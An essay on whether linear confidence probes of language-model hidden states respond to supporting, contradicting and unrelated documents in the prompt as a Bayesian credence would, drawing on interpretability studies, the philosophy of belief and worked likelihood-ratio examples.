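# Whether evidence in the prompt shifts a language model's probed confidence as it would a credence

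## Confidence probes and credences

A confidence probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input and returns a number between 0 and 1, which researchers often interpret as the model's confidence. In philosophy, a credence is a degree of belief in a particular statement, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Credences are supposed to rise with supporting evidence, fall with contrary evidence, and stay the same when new information is irrelevant. Several groups have added a document or a remark to the prompt and checked whether the probe's number changed. Most of them used open models of about 3 to 30 billion parameters, since a probe needs access to a model's internals. Few of them set out to learn whether the number was a credence.

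### Hidden states and how a probe reads them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. A typical model with 7 billion parameters has around 30 layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector for each token, called the hidden state, which is usually a few thousand numbers long. In the chat models that most people use, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The hidden state at the last word of a question can therefore reflect all the earlier text, including a pasted document, but not the answer that follows.

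Experiments can help decide which hidden states to probe. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-13B a false sentence placing Chicago in Canada, then replaced its hidden states one at a time with those from a true sentence about Toronto. Some of the swaps that pushed the model towards answering "TRUE" were at the sentence's last word and full stop, which suggests that the model gathers information about the whole statement there. They took the hidden states for their probes from there.

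To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on a set of texts, saves the hidden state h from one layer and one token of each, and labels each state 1 or 0 (say, for a true or a false statement). Logistic regression then finds a list of weights w and a constant b for which

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

comes out high on the states with label 1 and low on the others. The product w·h is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1: a sum of 0 gives p = 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88. This p is the probe reading. The language model itself does not change. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses exactly this formula, with a separate probe for each layer.

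Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe finds w without fitting, by subtracting the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones. In the larger models they tested, it classified about as well as logistic regression, and adding or subtracting its vector during the model's computation usually did more to flip the model's TRUE and FALSE verdicts than using the logistic regression vector.

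In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It then trains the probe so that its readings for the two versions, p⁺ and p⁻, add up to 1 without both settling at 0.5, by minimising [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)², averaged over all the questions.

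Studies of probes often report two scores, AUROC and expected calibration error. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) as the chance that a probe scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Expected calibration error sorts the probe's readings into bins and averages the gap between the average reading in each bin and the share of answers there that were right.

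Confidence readings can have a good AUROC but poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving every reading leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the order stays the same, but may ruin the calibration. Readings can also be well calibrated yet poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, like the forecasts of someone who always gives the historical average chance of rain. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) demonstrated this on 842 questions in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. The confidence that models stated in words had about half the calibration error of a score based on agreement among repeated answers (0.037 against 0.070), but it was only half as good at sorting right answers from wrong ones because it stayed close to the base rate.

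### What the probes learn to predict

What a probe measures depends on the label it is trained to predict. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) shows this with two probes on the same hidden states, one trained to predict the correct option and the other the option the model picks. Both work, the second often with over 90% accuracy, but they diverge. Probes called confidence probes are trained on at least four different labels.

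A truth probe is trained on sentences that the model did not write, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." Marks and Tegmark left out questions with answers attached, because "What country is Paris in? France" is not a statement and has no truth value. They also checked that their probes were not just measuring how probable the text was. Among sentences like "The city of Paris is not in France", the true ones tend to be less probable, and probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on them. Marks and Tegmark could not separate "true" from "commonly believed", since all of their statements were uncontroversial.

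**The correctness of the model's own answer.** To train a correctness probe, researchers have the model answer questions and label each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the official one. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the probe's performance depends a good deal on which token it reads. On trivia questions, a probe on Mistral-7b-instruct scored an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the last token of the answer, and 0.85 at the token containing the answer itself (the "Hartford" in a long sentence about Connecticut). Such probes transferred reasonably well between tasks that require similar skills and poorly otherwise.

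Some researchers probe the hidden state before the model answers, to predict whether the answer will be correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) described an early related measure, the "P(IK)" score (IK stands for "I know"), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They fine-tuned models to output the probability of answering a question correctly, so the training changed the models themselves.

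A question may be unanswerable because nobody knows the answer or because the accompanying passage doesn't contain it. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) reports linear classifiers that separate answerable from unanswerable questions, even when the model has invented an answer. Their F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was above 75% for every model and dataset.

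Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. To compute it, one samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Answering "Paris" three times gives 0, while answering "Naples", "Rome" and "Berlin" gives log 3, or about 1.1. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024) sampled ten answers per question, split the questions into high and low entropy, and trained probes to predict the split from a single hidden state. The label doesn't depend on the right answer, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times gets an entropy of 0.

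One word came to cover all of these because the four labels mostly agree on isolated questions. When you ask a capable model for the capital of France, the question is answerable, the answer is right, the samples agree and the corresponding statement is true. The vocabulary is also used loosely. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) calls a probe for the correctness of the final answer a "confidence probe", while *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) describes probes that elicit a model's "credence".

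A document in the prompt can make the labels differ. Suppose a model always answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, using stored knowledge, which it learned in training (also called parametric knowledge). Now suppose a document above the question wrongly gives the capital as Sydney, and the model follows it and answers "Sydney" every time. The table shows what a flawless probe of each kind would return, with a credence in the last row for comparison.

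| Quantity | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of "Canberra is the capital of Australia" | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness of the model's own answer | 1 | 0 |
| Whether the model could answer the question | 1 | 1 |
| Variation in meaning among sampled answers | 0 | 0 |
| Credence that Canberra is the capital | near 1 | lower |

The readings of three of the four probes do not change. A perfect truth detector's reading would not change either, because Canberra is still Australia's capital whatever the document claims. The correctness reading falls, but it now applies to the new answer, Sydney, rather than to Canberra.

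This last point complicates the use of real probes, which are far from perfect. Suppose a correctness probe reads 0.9 on "Canberra" before the document and 0.9 on "Sydney" after it. The two answers exclude each other, so if both readings were credences, the credence in Canberra would have dropped from 0.9 to at most 0.1, yet a chart of the readings would show no change. Testing whether a reading follows the evidence requires keeping the statement fixed while the evidence changes, or at least tracking which answer each reading belongs to.

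### Why accuracy on isolated questions is not enough

Most of the published evidence for confidence probes is high AUROC and low calibration error on questions without documents. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), for example, a probe on a forecasting model had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Forecasts that the model put at 0.93 came true only 70% of the time. The probe's lower error makes it a useful predictor of accuracy but does not make its reading a credence.

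A table could list how often a model correctly answers each type of question, such as 85% of the time for film stars and 40% for Olympic medals. Using the table to score new questions would give well-calibrated confidence and a respectable AUROC, even though the table contains no information about any particular film star. If a model's hidden states encode the type of question, a probe can learn the table from them. Calibration and AUROC on isolated questions then wouldn't show whether the probe's output is a credence.

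There is evidence that something like this accounts for part of what probes pick up. Kadavath and colleagues conceded in a footnote that their score might reflect how hard a question is in general. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on six models with a classifier that received only an unrelated model's embeddings of the question text. The text classifier did slightly better on the trivia questions that both had trained on. Ghosh and colleagues, whose probes predicted whether sampled answers would disagree, used an even simpler classifier, based on weighted word counts. In 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual question set, it did at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked. Kossen and colleagues suspected that one set of very high scores for Llama-2-7B came from the probe detecting yes-no questions,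 which have few possible answers.

I think probes still detect more than the type of question. At its best layer, the probe of Ghosh and colleagues beat the word counts in all 11 cases, by 0.04 to 0.13, although choosing the best of 21 layers somewhat inflates this margin. The probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues beat both the text classifier and the models' stated confidence by 5 to 22 AUROC points on new questions about cities and notable people, but none of these methods worked on school mathematics problems. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that early in a model's reasoning the hidden states add little once question difficulty is known, yet they still help to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which question type alone cannot do. So the hidden states carry information specific to the model and the answer, but these results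 don't establish whether that information behaves like a belief.

Without documents in the prompt, a model's confident mistakes don't settle whether a probe measures a credence or predicts accuracy. If a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, its credence in that answer should be high, while a perfect predictor of accuracy should give a low score. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that its probe fails to detect such answers. We would expect this from a credence, but also from a mediocre predictor that has learned which topics are easy and can't identify individual mistakes.

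Changing the evidence in the prompt and measuring how the probe's reading changes can distinguish a credence from a number that depends only on the question. A credence must respond to a document by an amount that Bayes' rule fixes once one knows how reliable the document is. On some philosophical accounts, this responsiveness is part of what makes a state a belief. Contrast-consistent search builds one law of probability into its probe, that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1, but this constrains the readings at a single moment and does not determine how they should change with new evidence.

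Such a test needs a frozen probe, which a researcher trains in one condition, usually without documents, and then applies unchanged in another. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, for example, fitted a probe to models' first answers in a conversation and never refitted it after the user spoke again. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also freezes the scaling of the hidden states. Freezing matters because a probe trained on prompts with documents could learn directly that helpful documents go with right answers, and its response to documents would then come from its training data. However, the new prompts may produce hidden states unlike any that the frozen probe was trained on, and its reading can shift for that reason alone. The test therefore needs unrelated documents as a control, alongside the ones that support or contradict the statement.

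## Whether responding to evidence is part of what makes a state a credence

Two people can take different attitudes to the same thought. Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, gives the example of Bob, who believes that coffee is acidic, and Jennifer, who only hypothesises that it is. According to functionalists about the mind, Bob's state is a belief because of what produces and changes it and what it changes in turn.

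The role of a credence, or degree of belief, is both to respond to evidence and to affect how its holder answers questions or places bets. A state that stayed at 0.9 whatever the evidence would lack the first part of this role, so it would not be a credence, even if it were accurate.

The argument assumes that responding to evidence is part of a credence's functional role, but a functionalist could define that role mainly by a belief's effects. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, emphasises behaviour. On his view, someone who sincerely endorses the claim that the working poor deserve as much respect as the well paid, but doesn't act accordingly, does not fully believe it.

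Van Leeuwen defines "factual belief", his term for ordinary beliefs such as the belief that dogs have noses, partly by how it responds to evidence. (The "religious credence" of his title is a separate attitude, not a degree of belief.) Factual beliefs are evidentially vulnerable, meaning that they tend to disappear, whether or not the person wants them to, when they conflict with perception, lead to a contradiction the person notices, or clash with other vulnerable beliefs. Seeing an empty garage ends your belief that your bike is inside, and perhaps also your belief that Bryan isn't using it, even if you haven't seen Bryan. A text-only language model perceives nothing, so its closest equivalent to a conflict with perception is a conflict with text in the prompt.

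He argues that we would survive poorly if we kept believing no hyenas were near after seeing fresh tracks. This shows why beliefs usually respond to evidence, but a belief that ignored the tracks might still be a belief, though a bad one. He also argues, following the philosopher Fred Dretske, that a belief can hardly be about an object unless it responds to what we perceive of that object. If that is right, a state that never responded to anything would have no content to believe.

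### Beliefs that resist the evidence

People often keep their beliefs despite strong evidence against them, so few states would count as beliefs if belief required a strong tendency to revise. Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, requires only that the person be able to revise the belief in response to evidence. Lowering the strength of a belief counts as revising it, so the condition extends naturally to credences.

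Her argument has two premises. Someone who has strong evidence against a belief rationally ought to revise it, and nobody is rationally obliged to do what their psychological mechanisms and skills don't allow. Someone who can't read Mandarin, for instance, isn't irrational for failing to correct a belief about a text after seeing its Mandarin translation. It follows that a state its holder couldn't revise with the mechanisms and skills they already have is not a belief.

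Helton considers a case from the philosopher Sharon Ryan in which you are so fond of a friend that you can't accept overwhelming evidence that she stole from you. In Helton's view, your conviction that she is innocent still counts as a belief, because you have the mechanisms for revising it, though your affection masks your capacity to respond to the evidence. If you lost the affection, you would change your mind.

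The reply could be used to defend any state that doesn't respond to evidence if nobody had to say what the mask was. It has force only when someone can name the mask and show, or at least make it likely, that the state would respond without it. Helton accepts that some states will fail, and imagines Sheryl, whose minor brain lesion leaves her unable to revise her view that the farmers' market is on Fridays. Sheryl sees flyers for the new Sunday market and hears about the change from friends, but still turns up every Friday. Helton concludes that Sheryl doesn't believe the market is on Fridays, and admits that this is counterintuitive.

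Sheryl is the hardest case for the claim that beliefs must be able to respond to evidence. She sincerely asserts her view, acts on it and reasons from it, so anyone who defines belief by its effects will say she believes it. Helton answers that other states can have all of these effects. Her example is a teenager in a novel who develops a lasting fantasy that her uncle is a vampire, to cope with his abuse. The girl sincerely asserts the fantasy, acts on it and reasons from it, but Helton thinks it is more plausibly a pretence than a belief. The example weakens the objection, but it doesn't settle whether Sheryl's view, which started out as an ordinary belief, is still one.

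Helton's distinction between mechanisms and passing states has a rough counterpart in a language model. The weights, which stay fixed after training, correspond to mechanisms and skills, and the hidden states a prompt produces correspond to passing mental states. If so, a probe reading that changed only after further training on the new fact would fail her condition, since she does not count abilities that a person would first have to acquire. A reading that didn't change in response to one document could still pass, because the model might have treated the source as unreliable, or an instruction elsewhere in the prompt might have masked the response. A researcher can check by removing the instruction or strengthening the source, and since the model starts each conversation in the same state, earlier attempts don't affect later ones. Only a failure to respond across a wide range of good evidence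 would count heavily against treating the probe reading as a credence.

Her argument may not apply to language models, since it starts from what a believer rationally ought to do, and it is unclear whether a model has any such obligations. If it doesn't apply, the case for models has to rest on the functional role alone. Van Leeuwen describes our intuitive expectations about how objects move as "intuitive beliefs", which he considers close cousins of factual beliefs. They guide our actions and imagination in every setting but are hard to change with evidence, and he suggests that natural selection, rather than evidence, has shaped them. Training might similarly shape some of a model's states, making them accurate and influential but very hard to change with a prompt. Whether to call such states beliefs is partly a choice of words, but they would not be credences in the sense that matters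 for this test.

Responding to evidence is better treated as a matter of degree. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, took the stricter view that irrelevant evidence should not move confidence at all. They tested the confidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o stated, without using probes. On school science questions, GPT-3.5's average stated confidence rose from 0.85 to 0.94 with a helpful passage, but fell to 0.71 with a passage that belonged to another question. These averages are for whatever answer the model gave each time, so they do not track credence in a fixed statement. A rule that disqualified any state moved by irrelevant text would probably disqualify most human beliefs too. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, argues that we can't attribute beliefs to anything without some standard of what a rational agent would believe, but accepts that people never fully meet such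 standards.

### Why responding is not enough

Responding to evidence is not enough to make a state a credence. A program could count the sentences in a prompt for and against the claim that Canberra is Australia's capital, and return the share in favour. It would pass a test with supporting, contradicting and unrelated documents, but it would have no credence in anything.

People also revise hypotheses in response to evidence, so responding to evidence can't be all that separates beliefs from other attitudes. Van Leeuwen adds two marks of factual belief, both about its effects. Factual beliefs guide action in every setting where they are relevant. What you know about Napoleon helps you in both a trivia quiz and a game of make-believe, whereas imagining that you are Napoleon affects only the game. Factual beliefs also supply the background for other attitudes. If you imagine Michelangelo's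 *David* falling off a boat, you imagine it sinking because you believe that marble sinks, but you don't come to believe that the statue is in the sea.

Levy, in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, disputes the first of these marks, arguing that beliefs about ordinary matters of fact can also fail to guide people outside certain contexts. If he is right, a credence could affect a model's answers in one kind of prompt but not in another. His objection doesn't challenge the simpler requirement that a belief affect something. The sentence-counting program doesn't meet even this requirement unless another process uses its output.

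### Herrmann and Levinstein's standards

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, offer a more detailed list of what to add. They begin with the usual methods for measuring human credences and explain why these fail for language models. Suppose you pay someone 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if a statement is true and 1 − x² if it is false, where x is the credence they report. If their real credence is c, their expected payment is

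c[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − c)(1 − x²),

which is largest when x = c, so honesty pays. But a language model can't collect the money, and there's no reason to think it would want it. Researchers can, however, read and alter its internal states, which they can't easily do with people. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore set four standards for an internal representation, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

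| Standard | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | High readings for truths and low ones for falsehoods, on matters the model should know about | "Paris is the capital of France" gets a high reading |
| Coherence | Readings that roughly obey the laws of probability and don't depend on wording | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" get the same reading |
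| Uniformity | One way of decoding the representation that works across subjects | A probe for statements about cities also works for numbers |
| Use | The model draws on the representation, as it would on a belief, to decide what to output | Making "umbrellas help keep people dry" register as false leads the model to recommend a newspaper in the rain |

They regard uniformity as the most pragmatic of the four. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject might in some sense have beliefs, but we would struggle to find them.

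Levinstein and Herrmann want several standards because any one of them is too easy to meet. In an earlier paper, they tested a method by Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained probes on true and false statements and reported high accuracy. The training statements contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but was not truth.

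Adding negations to the training data fixes that flaw, but Levinstein and Herrmann also object that researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled. Most settled truths are easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners, so a probe that detected either property would score well. Requiring coherence doesn't rule out these alternatives, because "most Westerners believe this" can also behave consistently across a statement and its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore criticised contrast-consistent search too, which trains a probe on coherence without labels.

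Putting documents in the prompt can rule out some of these alternatives. A false report about Sydney should lower a credence, but it would not change the reading of a perfect truth detector or of a probe that detected only what most Westerners believe. Documents also introduce new alternatives, because the report changes what the prompt claims and so would also lower the reading of a probe that detected agreement with the prompt.

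Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four standards to linear probes. In large models, the probes were highly accurate, and steering the hidden states along their directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was moderate, and training on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects. They conclude that these results fit some standard philosophical accounts of belief. However, none of the four standards concerns new evidence, so a representation could meet them all without ever changing in response to a document.

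### A new standard or coherence over time

Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard applies to a model's beliefs at one moment. They leave open whether to add a requirement about change, because philosophers disagree more about how beliefs should fit together over time than at a single moment. Within a single conversation, though, they think it may be reasonable to require some coherence over time, including that new information generally not dislodge certain beliefs. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, by Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, proposes a test of whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as its context grows. The test uses multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, so that the model's skill at solving problems doesn't affect the result.

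The standard Bayesian rule for change is conditionalisation. After learning E, your credence in H should equal the credence you previously had in H given E:

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E) = P₀(H and E) / P₀(E).

Suppose H is that Canberra is Australia's capital, and E is that a document gives the capital as Sydney. If you start with a credence of 0.2 in E and 0.1 in both H and E being true, your credence in H should be 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 after you see the document.

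However, coherence over time doesn't guarantee any response to evidence. Suppose you start with a credence of 0.9 that Canberra is the capital (H), 0.2 in E, and 0.18 in both H and E. After reading the document, your credence in H should be 0.18/0.2 = 0.9, the same as before. Someone who treated every document this way would obey conditionalisation perfectly and never change their mind about Canberra. Their mistake would be to treat documents about capitals as irrelevant to which city is the capital.

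Responding to evidence therefore requires coherence over time and starting credences that treat relevant evidence as relevant. This is close to a standard that Herrmann and Levinstein considered and rejected, that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence. They preferred accuracy because true beliefs do more to explain a model's success, and because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on much of the internet. The second reason is much weaker for a single document in a prompt, because a researcher who writes the document can control what it claims and how reliable its source appears, and can compare the model's confidence in a statement with and without it. Accuracy is also the wrong standard when the document is misleading, since a reasonable credence in a true statement should then go down.

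### Whether the reading belongs to the model

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the reading is the model's credence. On this view, the hidden state contains many kinds of information, and the probe turns some of it into a number between 0 and 1. The probe is trained to match labels or meet some other target, and that training doesn't require the number to match a degree of belief inside the model.

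In contrast-consistent search, for example, the second term of the training objective gives a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09 to readings of 0.7 for a statement and 0.3 for its negation, even though they add up to 1. Readings of 0.99 and 0.01 get a penalty of only 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards extreme readings even if the model is only moderately confident. Such a probe might show which way a model leans, but a reading of 0.99 doesn't mean that the model has a credence of 0.99.

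Logistic regression has a milder version of this problem. Taking the log odds of a reading, log(p / (1 − p)), undoes the function σ and leaves w·h + b. If adding a document changes the hidden state from h₁ to h₂, then a frozen probe's log odds change by

w·(h₂ − h₁).

The probe's only input is the model's hidden state, so any change in its reading must come from a change in that state, which partly answers the sceptic. But the size of the change also depends on the weights w, which come from the probe's training. Suppose a document lowers a reading from 0.9 to 0.7. Doubling w and the bias b would leave the ranking of statements, and so the AUROC, unchanged, but the reading would then fall from about 0.99 to 0.84. The direction of a shift is therefore better evidence about the model than its exact size. The direction is still uncertain evidence, because a probe with a different w could classify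 the training statements equally well and its reading could move the other way.

The use standard helps most here. If altering the hidden state along w changes the model's answers as a change of belief would, then the probe has found something the model uses. The results of Mendozza and Søgaard, and of Marks and Tegmark before them, support this for some probes. They don't fully answer the sceptic, because the same alteration might make a model more inclined to output "TRUE" without changing any belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. Making a model represent "people" as singular should change its next word from "are" to "is", but the effect of changing a belief depends on what else the model is doing, since the same belief can inform both an honest answer and a deceptive one.

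The sceptic's point also limits what a negative result can show. If a frozen probe's reading never moves, even when the prompt contains a convincing document, the reading is not a credence. But the model might still have a credence that did respond to the document, represented along a direction the probe doesn't read. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements could differ even between plain and negated statements about cities, and a document in the prompt might change it too.

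## What a credence should do with each kind of document

To test whether a probe reading behaves like a credence, a researcher first needs to know how far a credence should move. Bayes' rule gives the answer most simply in odds. The odds of a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.60 corresponds to odds of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives a form of the rule that amounts to

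posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the statement is true than if it is false. Evidence should raise the credence if its ratio is above 1 and lower it if the ratio is below 1. Evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 is irrelevant. For a positive result on a medical test, the ratio is the test's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate.

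### Documents as testimony

We can treat a document in a prompt as a test result and its source as the test. Suppose a source asserts a statement with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false, and otherwise denies it. An assertion then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a denial has a ratio of 1/9. If the prior is 0.60, an assertion raises the odds from 1.5 to 13.5, a probability of about 0.93. A denial lowers them to about 0.17, a probability of 0.14. The table also includes a weaker source, which asserts a statement with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false, and a statement with a prior of 0.95.

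| Document | Likelihood ratio | Credence from 0.60 | Credence from 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Support, reliable source | 9 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Contradiction, reliable source | 1/9 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Support, weaker source | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Contradiction, weaker source | 1/1.5 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Support, reliable source, plus a copy | 9 × 1 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

A copy would match the original whether or not the statement is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change the credence. A second source that reached the same conclusion independently would multiply the odds by 9 again, raising the credence from 0.93 to 0.99. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the second document is a copy. It then agrees with the first with probability 0.95 if the statement is true and 0.55 if it is false, so its ratio is about 1.7.

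The contradiction in the table lowers one credence by 0.46 and the other by 0.27, although the evidence is the same. Log odds remove this difference. As Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains, taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio.

The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.20, so the contradiction lowers the log odds by 2.20 whatever the prior. They fall from 0.41 to −1.79 for the first statement and from 2.94 to 0.75 for the second.

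This equality is useful because rescaling a probe's weights changes the size of its shifts but leaves equal shifts equal. Rescaling also preserves the ratio between two shifts. Support from the reliable source should move the log odds about 5.4 times as far as support from the weaker one, since log 9 / log 1.5 ≈ 5.4. These predictions assume that the probe's log odds are a straight-line function of the model's.

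Under Bayes' rule, a credence also can't rise after every document the source might produce. In the example with a prior of 0.60, the reliable source should assert the statement 58% of the time and deny it 42% of the time. The weighted average of the two possible posteriors, 0.58 × 0.93 + 0.42 × 0.14, is 0.60, the same as the prior. A reading that rises after both support and contradiction therefore can't be tracking a coherent credence.

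### When the reliability is unknown

Real documents rarely come with a known likelihood ratio. *Knowledge through social networks* suggests that one can treat unknown sources as moderately reliable, for instance right with probability 0.66. That gives a ratio of about 1.9, which would raise a credence from 0.60 to 0.74. The assumption has some basis, since people would hardly bother to communicate if others weren't right more often than wrong.

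Another approach is to judge the source by how plausible its claim is. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, discuss a model by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann in which a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect flips a coin. If the chance that the source is reliable is 0.8, it asserts truths with probability 0.9 and falsehoods with probability 0.1, as in the example above. When such a source contradicts a statement with a prior of 0.95, the chance that it is reliable should drop from 0.8 to 0.29. The contradiction still has a likelihood ratio of 1/9, because the 0.9 and 0.1 already allow for doubt about the source. But the source's next claim, on a separate topic, would have a ratio of only 1.8 instead of 9. Experimenters who put several documents from one source into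 a prompt should therefore not expect each document to have the same effect.

Collins and colleagues found that people trusted sources less after unexpected claims, and that a source's perceived reliability affected how much its message changed their beliefs. In their materials, either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict recommends treating a severe cough with either plenty to drink or valium. A related model by Olsson and Angere allows for sources that are wrong more often than right, such as a car dealer whose praise for one car is a reason to prefer the other. If a source is right only 20% of the time, its support for a claim has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 and should lower a credence of 0.60 in that claim to 0.27.

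Supporting and contradicting statements from the same source needn't be equally strong evidence. Suppose a manufacturer calls its product safe with probability 0.95 if it is safe and 0.85 if it isn't. Its assurance should raise a credence of 0.60 that the product is safe to only 0.63, but an admission of danger should lower it to 0.33. A small response to a supporting document is therefore not a sign of failure unless the researcher knows that the document warranted a larger one.

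How a document got into the prompt also affects how much it should shift a model's confidence. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) describes someone who learns that at least one of two tossed coins landed heads. If a sign announces this, the chance that both landed heads is 1/3. If the person instead sees one of the coins land heads, without being able to tell which, the chance is 1/2. Yablo thinks such cases call for a new updating rule, while the orthodox reply is to treat how the news arrived as part of the evidence. On either view, a model should respond differently to a document that a search engine found and one that a researcher planted. If researchers added a contradicting document for every claim, true or false, its likelihood ratio would be 1, and a model that detected this set-up would be right to leave its confidence unchanged.

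Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by inventing the setting. The prompts in *What Counts as Evidence* (2026) describe a fictional world, state which records only relay others, and in some cases give verified histories of the sources. The experimenters ask each question in a separate conversation, so the model's earlier answers never become part of the evidence. Researchers could test a frozen probe on prompts like these, with track records that fix the likelihood ratios in advance. For ordinary web pages and encyclopedia passages, Bayes' rule usually predicts only the direction of the shift.

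### What the rival hypotheses predict

The table compares a credence with six other things that a probe could be reading. In the first five columns, the statement S is true and is the model's answer without a document, as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" would be for most models. The repeated document is a copy of the supporting one, and the fictional document is a story in which S is false. In the last column, S is a false rival answer ("Sydney is the capital of Australia") that a credible source asserts. "Same" means that the reading is the same as without the document or, for the repeated document, the same as with one copy.

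| What the probe reads | Supporting | Contradicting | Unrelated | Repeated | Fictional | Credible but false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in S | up | down | same | same | same | up |
| Forecast that the next answer will be right | up | down | same | same | same | down |
| How settled the answer is | up | down, unless the model always switches | same | same or up | same | down, unless the model always switches |
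| Commitment to the current answer | same or up | same until the answer changes | same | same or up | same | same until the answer changes |
| Truth according to the text | up | down | same | same | down | up |
| Surface cue (words shared with S) | up | up | same | up | up | up |
| Fixed predictor that reads only the question | same | same | same | same | same | same |

These predictions are idealised. An unrelated document might distract a model and slightly lower a good forecast. A novel can also be weak evidence about the real world, since most novelists name capital cities correctly.

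Supporting and contradicting documents are enough to rule out the fixed predictor, whose reading can't change while the question stays the same. They can also expose a probe's reliance on a surface cue. A document that denies that Canberra is the capital contains nearly the same words as one that affirms it, so the reading of a probe that counts shared words would rise in both cases. Surface cues have affected truth probes before. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues note in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) that Azaria and Mitchell's probes also correlated with sentence length and word frequency.

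Truth according to the text is harder to tell from a credence. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes factual correctness from grounding, which is agreement with the supplied text, and notes that following a false text is acceptable only for grounding. Schouten and colleagues, who score probes on how they respond to premises, describe a similar contrast between a model that takes each assertion as true and one that relies on its own belief about the assertion. Stories separate the two if the statement is explicitly about the real world. Otherwise, "Sydney is the capital" could be a correct statement about the novel. Varying the source also separates them, because a measure of what the text claims would move equally for the reliable and the weaker source. It would also rise after support from a source that is usually wrong, when a credence should fall.

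### Credible but false documents

When a statement is true, a supporting document should raise both a model's credence in it and a good forecast of the model's accuracy, and a contradicting document should lower both. When the statement is false, a credible document asserting it should still raise the credence, but it should lower the forecast because the model is now more likely to answer wrongly.

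The test depends on choosing the right questions. Suppose that only two answers are possible, that the model gives whichever it finds more probable, and that the forecast uses only the model's own credences. If the model starts with a credence of 0.95 in Canberra, a false report with a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of Sydney raises its credence in Sydney from 0.05 to 0.32. The model still answers "Canberra", but the forecast drops from 0.95 to 0.68. With a ratio of 99, the model switches to "Sydney" and the forecast is its credence in Sydney, 0.84, which is still below the original 0.95.

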